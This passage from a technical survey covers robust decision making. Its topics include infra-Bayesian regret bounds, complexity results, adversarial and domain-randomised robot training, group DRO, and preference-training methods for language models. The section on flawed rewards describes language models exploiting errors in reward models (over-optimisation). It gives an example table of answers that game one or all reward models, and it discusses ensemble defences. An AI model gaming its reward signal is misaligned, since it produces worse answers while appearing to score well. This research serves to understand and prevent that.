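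The proof works the same way. As long as the average outcome agrees with the optimistic hypothesis, the agent earns at least roughly what that hypothesis guarantees, which is at least $V^*$ if the true hypothesis is still on the list. When the average disagrees, the agent can narrow the list considerably. It can do so only about $D_Z^2$ times, up to logarithmic factors, before the remaining uncertainty is too small to matter.

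### What the regret depends on

Kosoy proves that the regret of IUCB is at most

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^2\, D_W^{5/6}\sqrt{T} + D_Z^2\, C\Big),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. $D_W$ is the number of independent equations that a hypothesis imposes on the average outcome, and $C$ is the range of the rewards. The average regret per round thus falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. The size of the arm set does not matter, because the algorithm only ever plays arms that are best under some hypothesis.

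The parameter $S$ measures the angle at which the set of allowed averages meets the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the possible outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and a hypothesis restricts the average to a horizontal line across it. At height 0.99, the allowed averages extend 0.14 to either side of the centre, and at height 0.98 they extend 0.20. An error of 0.01 in the estimated height therefore moves the worst case by almost six times as much. For a line through the centre, the same error has almost no effect. The closer the line is to a tangent, the smaller $S$ is and the more data the agent needs.

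$R$ is the largest size of a hypothesis vector, measured on a scale that depends on how strongly the hypothesis can affect the equations. Both parameters stay small in some natural cases. If the outcome is a sequence of $n$ events and each hypothesis fixes some of their probabilities given the earlier events, then $S = 1$ and $R$ is at most $4n$. This covers Kosoy's example of a doctor who can predict some of a patient's symptoms from the treatment and the other symptoms, but has no model of one symptom.

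The regret can be much lower if there is a clear gap between good and bad arms. It grows only in proportion to $\log T$ if the best arm's guaranteed reward exceeds the highest possible expected reward of every suboptimal arm by at least a fixed amount $g$. The constant of proportionality includes the factor $D_Z^4/(S^2g)$.

The lower bounds show that no algorithm can do without some dependence on $D_Z$, $S$ and $R$:

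- Ordinary linear bandits, in which every hypothesis allows just one average reward per arm, are a special case. Their known lower bound implies that regret must grow at least in proportion to $D_Z\sqrt T$.
- In a family of problems where the allowed sets become almost tangent as $T$ grows, regret is at least of order $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$ for arms in $D$ dimensions. With $D = 21$ this is $T^{0.9}$.
- In a problem with only two-dimensional hypotheses, regret can grow linearly with $T$ if $R$ is as large as $T^{3/2}$.

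The second result also explains why IUCB requires hypotheses in the form of equations. In the limit, the almost tangent sets become half-spaces, which correspond to inequalities such as "the average is at least 5". An inequality can be far harder to learn than an equation that takes just as few numbers to write down.

### General regret bounds and robust MDPs

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to hypotheses of any form. Their method has two parts: an estimator that predicts what each action will lead to, and a rule that turns the predictions into a probability distribution over actions. Let $\hat M$ be the current estimate and $f^M(a)$ the guaranteed reward of action $a$ under hypothesis $M$. One version of the rule chooses action probabilities $p$ to solve

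$$\min_{p}\,\max_{M}\Big\{\max_a f^{M}(a) - E_{a\sim p}\big[f^{\hat M}(a)\big] - \gamma\, E_{a\sim p}\big[D^2(\hat M(a)\to M(a))\big]\Big\}.$$

The first two terms are the regret the agent would expect if $M$ were true and its estimate predicted the rewards correctly. The last term, weighted by γ, lowers the total for actions that would reveal a conflict between the estimate and $M$. A small value means that under every hypothesis, the agent either earns nearly the guaranteed reward or learns a lot. Dylan Foster and coauthors developed this approach for ordinary models, and the quantity is called the *decision-estimation coefficient*.

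The distance $D$ has to be asymmetric for sets of distributions. It is zero whenever the estimate lies inside the set that $M$ allows, because an observation cannot count against a hypothesis that permits it. Estimation is also harder than with single distributions, because a simple average of past outcomes may overestimate the rewards by a constant amount in every round. Appel and Kosoy therefore use an estimator modelled on a prediction market.

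They prove upper and lower bounds on regret in terms of a version of this coefficient. The bounds are not tight, but they determine exactly which hypothesis classes allow regret to grow like $T^\alpha$ for some $\alpha < 1$. For the linear problems that IUCB handles, the new upper bound is proportional to $D_Z$ instead of $D_Z^2$.

The theory also covers robust MDPs in which the agent must learn the ambiguity set by acting in the real environment. Most research on learning in robust MDPs instead assumes that the agent trains on the nominal model, usually a simulator, and knows how far reality may deviate from it. Appel and Kosoy consider $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, and treat the policy for a whole episode as one action. With $n$ states and $m$ actions per state, the regret against the best guaranteed value is at most

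$$\tilde O\big(H\sqrt{n^3 m\,T}\big).$$

The best earlier bound was $\tilde O(H^2 (nmT^2)^{1/3})$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower once $T$ exceeds $n^7m/H^6$. With 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, that threshold is 40 episodes for 10 states and 400 million for 100 states. The modest benchmark is essential because regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

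These results cover how much data an agent needs but not how much computing time. The method has to optimise over all policies and all hypotheses, and Appel and Kosoy state that it is not computationally efficient. The only polynomial-time algorithm they know of with regret proportional to $\sqrt T$ requires the agent to observe nature's moves, which is unrealistic if "nature" stands for whatever the agent cannot model.

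### Which robust bandits are tractable

Kosoy and Pathak gave the first efficient algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ for robust bandits with infinitely many arms. They call a learner efficient if its running time is polynomial in $T$ and the size of the problem description, and its regret is at most a polynomial in that size times $T^{1-\alpha}$ for some fixed $\alpha > 0$. Requiring only that the average regret vanish would be too weak, because a learner could put off an exponentially long calculation until $T$ was large enough for the running time to be polynomial in $T$.

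Their positive result requires five conditions. The arms $x$ form a ball, the outcomes $y$ form a ball, the reward is linear in both, and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome by equations of the form

$$Cy + Bx + d = 0.$$

The agent does not know $B$, $C$ or $d$. The allowed sets must also stay a known distance from being tangent to the ball, as measured by $S$.

The learner keeps a record of past averages as a matrix $V$. From $V$ it can compute a penalty $p_V(x,y)$, which is small if the combination of arm and outcome resembles what it has already seen and large if it does not. It scores each arm by

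$$\min_{y}\,\big[r(x,y) + \lambda\, p_V(x,y)\big].$$

Nature may thus pick any outcome but incurs a penalty for unfamiliar ones, much as it does for disturbances in H-infinity control. This makes the scores optimistic, because a bad outcome lowers an arm's score only if the learner has evidence that such outcomes occur. The learner plays the arm with the highest score until the average outcome $\bar y$ over $n$ plays is clearly unfamiliar, meaning that $n\,p_V(x,\bar y) \ge 1$. It then adds this average to $V$ and recomputes the scores.

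Each update at least doubles the determinant of $V$, so there are only about $\log T$ updates. The regret between consecutive updates is at most $\lambda + n/\lambda$, up to logarithmic factors and problem-dependent constants. Choosing $\lambda$ close to $\sqrt T$ gives a total regret of $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$, which no algorithm can improve by more than logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound of $\tilde O(T^{2/3})$, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement.

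The remaining difficulty is finding the arm with the highest score, because each score is a minimum. Duality turns the minimum into a maximum, so the learner can maximise over the arm and the dual variables together. The combined problem is not concave, but it has a quadratic objective and only six quadratic constraints in any number of dimensions. In 2016, Daniel Bienstock gave a polynomial-time method for problems with a fixed number of such constraints.

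This is why the shape of the sets matters. A ball needs a single quadratic constraint in any number of dimensions, whereas a cube needs more constraints as the dimension grows. Kosoy and Pathak show that replacing either ball with a shape that has corners can make the problem hard, and so can more general equations:

| Arms | Outcomes | Equations | Efficient learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ball | ball | $Cy+Bx+d=0$ | yes |
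| simplex | ball | $Cy+Bx+d=0$ | yes |
| ball | simplex | $Cy+Bx+d=0$ | no |
| cube | ball | $Cy+Bx+d=0$ | no |
| ball | ball | coefficients of $y$ may depend on $x$ | no |

A *simplex*, such as a triangle, is the set of all weighted averages of its corners. When the arms form a simplex, the agent needs only the corners, so it can use Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits with finitely many arms. A cube also has finitely many corners, but their number doubles with each added dimension. "No" means that an efficient randomised learner would give an efficient randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, and an efficient deterministic learner would imply P = NP.

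The limitation in the third row is the most serious. If there are finitely many outcomes, their probabilities form a simplex, so the efficient algorithm does not cover the most common way to describe discrete outcomes.

In these three cases, planning is hard even if the agent knows the true hypothesis. The proof for the cube again uses the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. An arm gives every vertex a number between −1 and 1, and its guaranteed reward rises with the sum of the squared differences across all links. The best arm therefore uses only −1 and 1, and these values mark the two groups of the best split. An efficient learner would make this planning problem easy, because one could run it against a simulation of nature's worst response to each arm, then pick at random one of the arms it played.

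The hardness in the last row comes from finding the best arm, not from pessimism. In that proof, every arm has exactly one allowed average outcome, so there is no worst case to find. The equations force the outcome's coordinates to equal products of the arm's coordinates. Finding the best arm then means maximising a cubic polynomial, and the maximum gives the size of a network's largest clique.

Learning can also be hard when planning is easy. In another example, each hypothesis and each arm corresponds to a group of $k$ vertices, and the best arm under a hypothesis is the one with the same group. Nature now shows the agent the same network in every round, which is consistent with every hypothesis whose group is a clique in that network. To earn the guaranteed reward, the agent has to find such a clique, which is NP-hard.

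### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learner. It handles only problems with no states and finitely many outcomes.

The agent stores a list of pairs, each made up of a weighted probability distribution and a number called the *offset*. After an observation, it keeps the part of each distribution that fits and adds to the offset the reward it would have expected after the other observations. The offset stops the agent from abandoning a good plan. In the earlier example with two coins, the agent planned to bet on X whatever it heard, for a guaranteed 5. If it then hears that the coins match, the offset under the prior with parameter $q$ is $5-5q$ and betting adds $5q$, for a total of 5.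 Taking the sure 4 adds only 2, because a match had a probability of one half. The total would then fall to 2 in the worst case, so the agent still bets on X.

When the list has a single entry, the agent should act as an ordinary Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues confirmed this in four two-armed bandits, where it made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

In a second test, nature chose each arm's success probability again each round, from 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and from 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always played arm 2, which guarantees a success probability of at least 0.4. It had lower worst-case regret than Bayesian agents that put all their weight on a single pair of endpoints, one from each range. But as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

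The most informative test had two arms, one that succeeded with probability 0.7 and one with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm was a trap because it also carried a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was better and took the worst case over whether the world was risky. Some Bayesian agents were greedy and maximised expected reward at every step. Others used *Thompson sampling*, which draws a model at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. Regret here is relative to an agent that knows everything about the world.

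| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 125 | 7.5% |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 610 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595 | 950 | 64.5% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
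| 1% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The figures imply that each run had 100 pulls and that the trapped arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, which makes the average loss 9.6 per pull of that arm. The infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it once, and the misinformed Bayesians more than 60 times. But once a greedy Bayesian knows which arm succeeds more often, it only has to give risky worlds a probability above 4% to avoid that arm, since 0.7 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.3. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage in this test therefore depends on the Bayesian being confident and wrong.

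When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent lost almost as much as possible, because it learned which arm was better and then avoided it. Even a Bayesian that always pulled the trapped arm in risky worlds would have lost only about 10 per run on average, compared with about 40 for the infra-Bayesian agent. By Kosoy's benchmark, however, the infra-Bayesian agent has almost no regret, because an agent that knows the success probabilities but not whether there is a trap can guarantee only 0.3 per pull, which is what the worse arm yields.

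Aryal and colleagues also tested *Newcomb's problem*, in which a predictor puts 10 in an opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box. A second box contains 1. The agent correctly took only the opaque box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. Its success came from evaluating whole policies, including their effect on the prediction, and did not depend on worst-case reasoning.

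Continuous states, large classes of hypotheses and neural networks are still out of reach for this implementation.

### Worst cases over a Bayesian posterior

An agent can also be cautious by keeping ordinary, complete models and a Bayesian posterior, but planning for the worst model that the posterior still makes plausible. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), the agent ranks the models by posterior probability and takes the most probable ones until their total probability reaches a threshold β. It then maximises its worst-case expected reward over these models. Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent can hand control to a mentor, such as a human.

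Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while its probability of asking for help tends to zero. If β is close enough to 1, the agent is also very unlikely to cause certain kinds of events that have never happened before. This guarantee requires the class to include models in which such an event is disastrous.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a guardrail that vets another system's actions. The guardrail searches for plausible hypotheses that predict harm, uses them to bound the probability of harm under the true hypothesis, and can block an action if the bound is too high.

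Both approaches need the true model to remain among the plausible ones. Let $w$ be its prior probability and $w_t$ its posterior probability after $t$ observations. By Bayes' rule, $w/w_t$ is the probability of the data under the agent's mixture of models divided by their probability under the true model. The expected value of this ratio under the true model is at most 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $w_t$ always stays above $\delta w$. For $w = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it stays above 0.0005 with probability at least 0.95, and a threshold of $\beta = 0.9995$ is then high enough to keep the true model in the set.

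If the true model has no prior weight, the argument fails and pessimism may offer no protection. In the coin example at the start of this section, the 20% model has a posterior probability below one in a million after 200 tosses. Only the 90% model remains plausible, so even the cautious agent pays 0.80 for a ticket worth 0.60. An infra-Bayesian agent also needs a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis can leave unspecified whatever the agent cannot model.

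The cautious choice is also hard to compute. At most 2,000 models can have a posterior probability of 0.0005 or more, but finding them in a huge class may require an infeasible search. Cohen and Hutter describe an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to approximate the posterior efficiently. Even with a short list of plausible models, the earlier hardness result for two kernels applies to an agent that plans many steps ahead. A guardrail avoids this planning problem because it only evaluates one proposed action under each model.

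## Worst-case training of neural networks

A neural network that controls a robot or writes text can have thousands to billions of adjustable weights. Nobody can compute the best setting of so many weights exactly, and often nobody can compute the worst case for a given setting either. Engineers therefore improve both the weights and the estimate of the worst case in small steps. This often makes a network more robust, but the result no longer comes with a guarantee, and the benefit tends to shrink outside the conditions covered in training.

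### Alternating gradient steps

Let θ stand for the learner's weights, φ for the adversary's choice and $L(\theta,\phi)$ for the learner's loss. Training repeats two steps:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta_\phi \nabla_\phi L(\theta,\phi), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\phi).$$

The adversary moves in the direction that raises the loss, and the learner in the direction that lowers it. Depending on the application, φ may be a set of weights on the training data, the parameters of a simulator, or a second neural network that applies forces to a robot.

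These steps may not converge. Suppose the loss is $xy$, where the learner chooses $x$ and the adversary chooses $y$. The solution is $x=y=0$. If both sides move at once with a step size of 0.1, each round multiplies their squared distance from the solution by 1.01, so they spiral outwards. If they take turns, they circle it forever. When the loss is convex in the learner's choice and concave in the adversary's, as it is here, averaging the successive choices solves the problem. But averaging the weights of several neural networks does not generally give a network with their average behaviour.

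What an efficient method can hope to find depends on the shape of the loss:

| Loss in the learner's choice | Loss in the adversary's choice | What efficient methods can find |
|---|---|---|
| convex | concave | a nearly optimal solution |
| not convex | concave | a local solution |
| not convex | not concave | in general, not even a local solution |

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that finding a local solution to a min-max problem is PPAD-hard. This means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves, without any assumption about PPAD, that algorithms that can look up the loss and its gradient at any point need a number of lookups that grows exponentially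 with the number of variables. This result holds even for a very weak definition of a solution, which requires only that neither side can gain much by a small move. When there is no adversary, gradient descent finds such a point in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps for an error of $\varepsilon$.

These results are for the hardest losses, and a particular training problem may be much easier. But the table shows that the structure of the ambiguity set matters even when the learner is a neural network. If the adversary only chooses weights on a fixed list of data sets or simulators, the loss is linear in those weights and the second row applies. If the adversary is itself a neural network, the third row applies.

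The guarantee is also lost when a trained adversary replaces the linear programme. The worst case computed by a linear programme bounds the loss for every prior in the set. A trained adversary finds a bad case but not necessarily the worst one, so the learner's loss against it may be well below the true worst case.

### Robots trained with an adversary

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) applied the alternating procedure to simulated robots. Its method, RARL, treats errors in the model as disturbances, an idea from H-infinity control. At every step, an adversary network receives the state and applies forces to chosen points on the robot, such as its feet. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. The algorithm trains the robot's policy for a while with the adversary frozen, then trains the adversary with the policy frozen, and repeats.

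The ambiguity set contains every way of choosing forces up to a fixed strength. As in an s-rectangular robust MDP, the adversary chooses a new force in each state without seeing the robot's current action. Pinto and colleagues warn that an adversary that is too strong makes learning unstable and can prevent the robot from ever completing the task.

"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) trained 50 policies for each of five tasks. The RARL policies generally did better than ordinary ones when the robot's mass or the ground's friction changed, neither of which the adversary had ever altered. With mass and friction unchanged, the best RARL policy scored 7% and 8% higher than the best ordinary one on two tasks, and about the same on the other three.

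Later tests were less favourable. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) tested each trained agent against adversaries from other training runs. These adversaries obeyed the same limits, so a true maxmin policy would have coped with them. Agents trained against one adversary did well against it but badly against the others, while agents trained against three were generally robust to all the adversaries. Training against a single adversary had apparently prepared the agent for that adversary's behaviour rather than for the whole set.

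A stricter test is to freeze the policy and train a new adversary against it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) did this with ten random seeds per policy. It found that RARL performed fairly well under random action noise, and that a method using a group of adversaries performed better against trained adversaries. But one version of the group method did poorly even against the worst adversary in its own training group.

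Some problems have enough structure to restore a guarantee. *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020) restricts a network's actions to those that robust control theory can prove are stabilising. Under the worst disturbances within the stated limits, the restricted networks remained stable, while RARL either became unstable or had much larger losses. The proof requires known limits on the disturbance and a model of the system that is close to the linear systems of classical control.

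### Domain randomisation

*Domain randomisation* draws new physical parameters, such as masses and friction, at the start of each training episode and maximises the average reward, without using an adversary. It is therefore an approximate form of Bayesian planning with a single prior over simulators. A policy can have a high average reward and still fail completely in a few simulators.

Each simulator stays fixed for a whole episode, whereas RARL's adversary can change its forces at every step. So a policy with memory can use the early part of an episode to work out which simulator it is in.

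*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compares the two approaches on an *inverted pendulum*, a pole that a moving cart must keep upright. Lee and Lee trained each method 20 times and tested it with a constant sideways force on the pole and, separately, with changed masses. The table gives the average cost, so lower is better.

| Training | Normal conditions | Constant force of 6 | Worst change in masses |
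|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL, forces up to 2.5 | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |

Training with randomised masses cut the cost under the worst mass change by 39%, but nearly doubled it under a strong force. The mass changes tested were all within the training range, while the force was outside the set of models used in training. RARL performed about the same as ordinary training in every column, although the test force was more than twice the strongest force its adversary could apply.

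Lee and Lee's method, CoDRA, is designed to keep the adversary from becoming too aggressive. The adversary maximises the ratio of the robot's cost to the energy of the disturbance, so it gains from pushing harder only if the cost rises proportionally faster than the square of the force. H-infinity control bounds a similar ratio, but CoDRA does not search for the ratio's highest possible value and provides no such bound.

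CoDRA did not do especially well on the single pendulum, but on a harder version with two linked poles it fell in 8% of episodes under a constant force of 4, while every other method fell in at least 54%. At a force of 6, just beyond the adversary's limit of 5, it fell in 78% and the others in 87–100%. It also had the lowest cost for eight of nine combinations of pole masses, although it had trained only with forces. It was among the worst for the ninth, which had a light lower pole and a heavy upper one.

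### Concentrating on bad simulators

An intermediate approach starts from a prior over simulators and lets the adversary shift probability towards those where the policy does badly. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use a list of simulators with prior weights $\rho_k$. If $h_k$ is the policy's estimated value in simulator $k$, the adversary chooses

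$$w_k \;\propto\; \rho_k\, e^{-\beta h_k},$$

with β just large enough to use up a limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior. This is the same tilting that gave the worst case for a divergence ball in a one-stage problem. For example, if three equally likely simulators have values of 10, 8 and 2, then β = 0.2 gives them weights of 0.13, 0.20 and 0.67. A β of zero gives domain randomisation, and a very large β puts all the weight on the worst simulator.

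A second adversary tilts the next-state probabilities within an episode towards states of lower value. Solving for the right amount of tilt at every step would take too long, so a small network predicts it. The whole method is called RAPO. Both adversaries only reweight outcomes that some simulator on the list can produce.

Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on a simulated drone that carries a load on a cable. They trained it with loads up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 m long. The test outside this range used a 0.5 kg load, a 1 m cable, and random forces and torques up to twice as strong. The methods in the comparison included EPOpt, which trains on the worst fraction of randomly drawn simulators.

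| Method | Tracking error in range (cm) | Crashes out of range | Tracking error out of range (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 7.6 | 0% | 9.4 |
| Domain randomisation | 7.8 | 12% | 14.6 |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 16% | 13.9 |
| RARL | 8.4 | 25% | 15.2 |
| Ordinary training (PPO) | 7.5 | 40% | 18.2 |

RAPO lost almost no performance in normal conditions and did much better than the other methods outside them. The reported errors exclude episodes that ended in a crash, which makes the methods that crashed often look better than they were. The crash rates are also less precise than they look. Kim and Sreenath report that they come from 20 episodes, but 20 episodes can only give multiples of 5%, not 12% or 16%. The test used one setting well outside the training range, without a search for the worst one.

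### A broad benchmark

In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 robust learning methods with six standard ones under 220 changes to simulated walking, driving, navigation and manipulation tasks. On their scale, 0 is usually the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert or a similar reference. On average, the robust methods outscored the standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the largest.

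Part of this lead came from better underlying algorithms. The methods that used RARL or domain randomisation gained 6.6 points over the algorithms they were built on (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 9.6). Methods that learned only from a fixed data set gained between −0.1 and 3.8 points.

In the walking tasks, domain randomisation varied gravity, body dimensions and motor strength by up to 10% during training. The tests varied them by up to 40%, so most test conditions were outside its training range. It was still the best method for changes in the robot's physics, and for delays in carrying out actions, which its training had not included. In general, the kind of change a method was designed for was a poor guide to where it did best.

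When several changes occurred together, even the two strongest methods fell below half of their normal scores. Methods that performed robustly were also not always safe. In a drawer-opening test, domain randomisation matched the 99.6% success rate of SPiDR, a method designed to respect safety limits. But domain randomisation never kept the strain on the robot's joints within the set limit, while SPiDR did so in 84% of episodes.

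Most of these scores are averages over a list of changes, so they measure whether a method tends to help when conditions differ, but not its lowest return over a set.

### Training for the worst group

A classifier can have a low average error and still fail on a small part of its data. Suppose it is trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds in the training photographs are in front of water. It can do well on average by using the background, but misclassify most waterbirds on land.

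*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, divides the data into groups, here by bird and background, and minimises the loss in the worst one:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \ell_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g\, \ell_g(\theta).$$

Here $\ell_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, and the weights $q_g$ are nonnegative and sum to one. The ambiguity set consists of all mixtures of the groups. Written for all groups at once, the update rule is

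$$q_g \;\leftarrow\; \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta\,\ell_g(\theta)}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta\,\ell_h(\theta)}}, \qquad \theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - \alpha \sum_g q_g \nabla \ell_g(\theta).$$

If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, a step with η = 1 changes the weights to 0.31 and 0.69. The network then learns mostly from the second group until that group's loss falls. This procedure provably converges for convex losses.

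*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) shows that worst-case training can fail completely with large neural networks. A large network can fit every training example perfectly, so its training loss is close to zero in every group. This solves the worst-case problem on the training data, so changing the group weights makes no difference. But the network may have learned the general rule for the large groups and only memorised the few examples in the small ones, in which case it still fails on new examples from the small groups.

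Sagawa and colleagues stopped the network from fitting the data perfectly, either by ending training early or by adding an unusually strong penalty on large network weights. Fitting one group better can then mean fitting another worse, so the group weights $q_g$ matter again. With this change, group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high. This gain required both the robust objective and the regularisation.

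Later work found simpler methods that do about as well. In 2022, Badr Youbi Idrissi and coauthors reported that balancing the data, by discarding examples from large groups or giving more weight to small ones, matched the best specialised methods on the usual tests. The same year, Polina Kirichenko and coauthors found that retraining only the last layer of an ordinary network on a small balanced data set is often enough. The network had already learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer relied too heavily on the background. Balancing the data may therefore matter more than letting the adversary adjust the weights during training.

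All these methods need group labels for at least some examples. Without them, one can take the worst case over every subset that contains at least, for example, a tenth of the examples. This is the conditional value-at-risk from one-stage problems, and it covers every group of that size. But it also covers a group made up of all the mislabelled examples, on which the network should do badly.

Evan Liu and coauthors proposed a cruder approach in 2021. They train a network briefly, find the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second network with more weight on those examples. On four tasks, this closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. The method still required group labels for a small validation set, to choose settings such as the length of the first stage.

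These experiments test the networks on new examples from the groups in the training data. A classifier that does well in every group will do well on any mixture of them, but neither the theory nor these tests cover a new group, such as photographs of birds on snow.

### Language models and flawed rewards

Developers often train a language model on human judgments of its answers. They first fit a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. The reward model is imperfect, and too much optimisation produces answers that exploit its mistakes. The predicted reward then keeps rising while the answers get worse, a problem called *over-optimisation*.

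One remedy is to train several reward models $R_1,\dots,R_k$ and use the lowest score. With $q$ for the prompt, $a$ for the answer and π for the language model, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; E_{q,\;a\sim\pi}\Big[\min_{i} R_i(q,a)\Big] \;-\; \beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The last term keeps the language model close to $\pi_0$, its state before this stage of training. The ambiguity set in the first term is the list of reward models. Because the minimum is inside the expectation, a different reward model can be the worst for each answer, much as an sa-rectangular set allows a separate worst case for each state and action. This is more cautious than averaging each model's reward over answers and then taking the minimum, but it needs no adversary because the minimum of a few numbers is easy to compute.

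*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains why the minimum helps and the mean may not. As long as one reward model does not overrate an answer, the language model cannot gain by exploiting the others. Consider three answers to the same prompt:

| Answer | Scores from three reward models | Mean | Minimum | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6, 5, 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
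| Exploits a flaw in the first model | 16, 2, 3 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Exploits a flaw in all three | 9, 8, 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

If only the first two answers are available, choosing by the mean favours the bad one, while choosing by the minimum favours the sound one. Neither method protects against the third answer.

The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained an ensemble of smaller reward models on its judgments, some of which they deliberately reversed. They then optimised a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against the ensemble. When the language model produced many answers and the ensemble picked the best, ranking answers by the ensemble's lowest score almost eliminated over-optimisation and improved the true score by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, using the lowest score reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty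 for moving away from $\pi_0$ prevented it.

How well this works outside the ensemble depends on whether the reward models make different mistakes. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and coauthors found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of flawed rewards but do not eliminate it, because all the members can make the same errors. Ensembles worked better when each member was pretrained separately, but pretraining, the long first stage of learning from general text, takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead uses one shared network with a separate final layer for each member, which saves computation but makes shared mistakes more likely.

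### Uncertain preferences

Developers can also train a language model directly on people's comparisons of answers, without a separate reward model. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) take the worst case over distributions of comparisons near the training data, using either a Wasserstein or a Kullback-Leibler ball. They aim to handle users whose preferences differ from those of the people who supplied the data, and their experiments show substantially better results under such shifts. A Kullback-Leibler ball gives more weight to comparisons that the model currently gets wrong. Some of these may come from under-represented users, but others are errors in the data.

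*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) deals with errors in the labels. An annotator ranks several answers to a prompt, and with probability ρ that ranking may be replaced by any other. As with the contamination set in one-stage problems, the worst-case loss is a weighted average of the loss for the observed ranking and the loss for the worst one. Eight answers have 40,320 possible rankings, but the worst is always the exact reverse of the model's own, so it can be found by sorting the model's scores.

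The ordinary loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of the annotator's choice, so training pushes the model towards complete certainty. With two possible answers and ρ = 0.1, the worst-case loss is lowest when the model gives that choice a probability of 90%, so training no longer pushes it to be certain of a label that may be wrong. In the experiments, training with the worst-case loss largely preserved performance when the labels were clean and improved it when they were noisy.

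Domain randomisation also works for language models. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to use software tools while randomly disturbing parts of its training environment. Compared with training in an undisturbed environment, this reduced the drop in performance from disturbed rewards by 11.9 percentage points, or about a quarter. It also reduced the drop from runtime errors by 8.4 points, again about a quarter, although the training had included no such errors. The model had probably learned to keep trying after a failure, which helps with many kinds of problem. The training made no difference when the model had to choose between tools with the same name.

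## How large to make the set, and alternatives to the worst case

Simulator designers usually choose the range of masses or friction by judgement. An agent with data from the real environment can instead set the size of its ambiguity set statistically. But a set that very probably contains the truth is often larger than necessary for the decision. Several other rules use the same set but are less pessimistic than the worst-case rule.

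### A guarantee with a stated confidence

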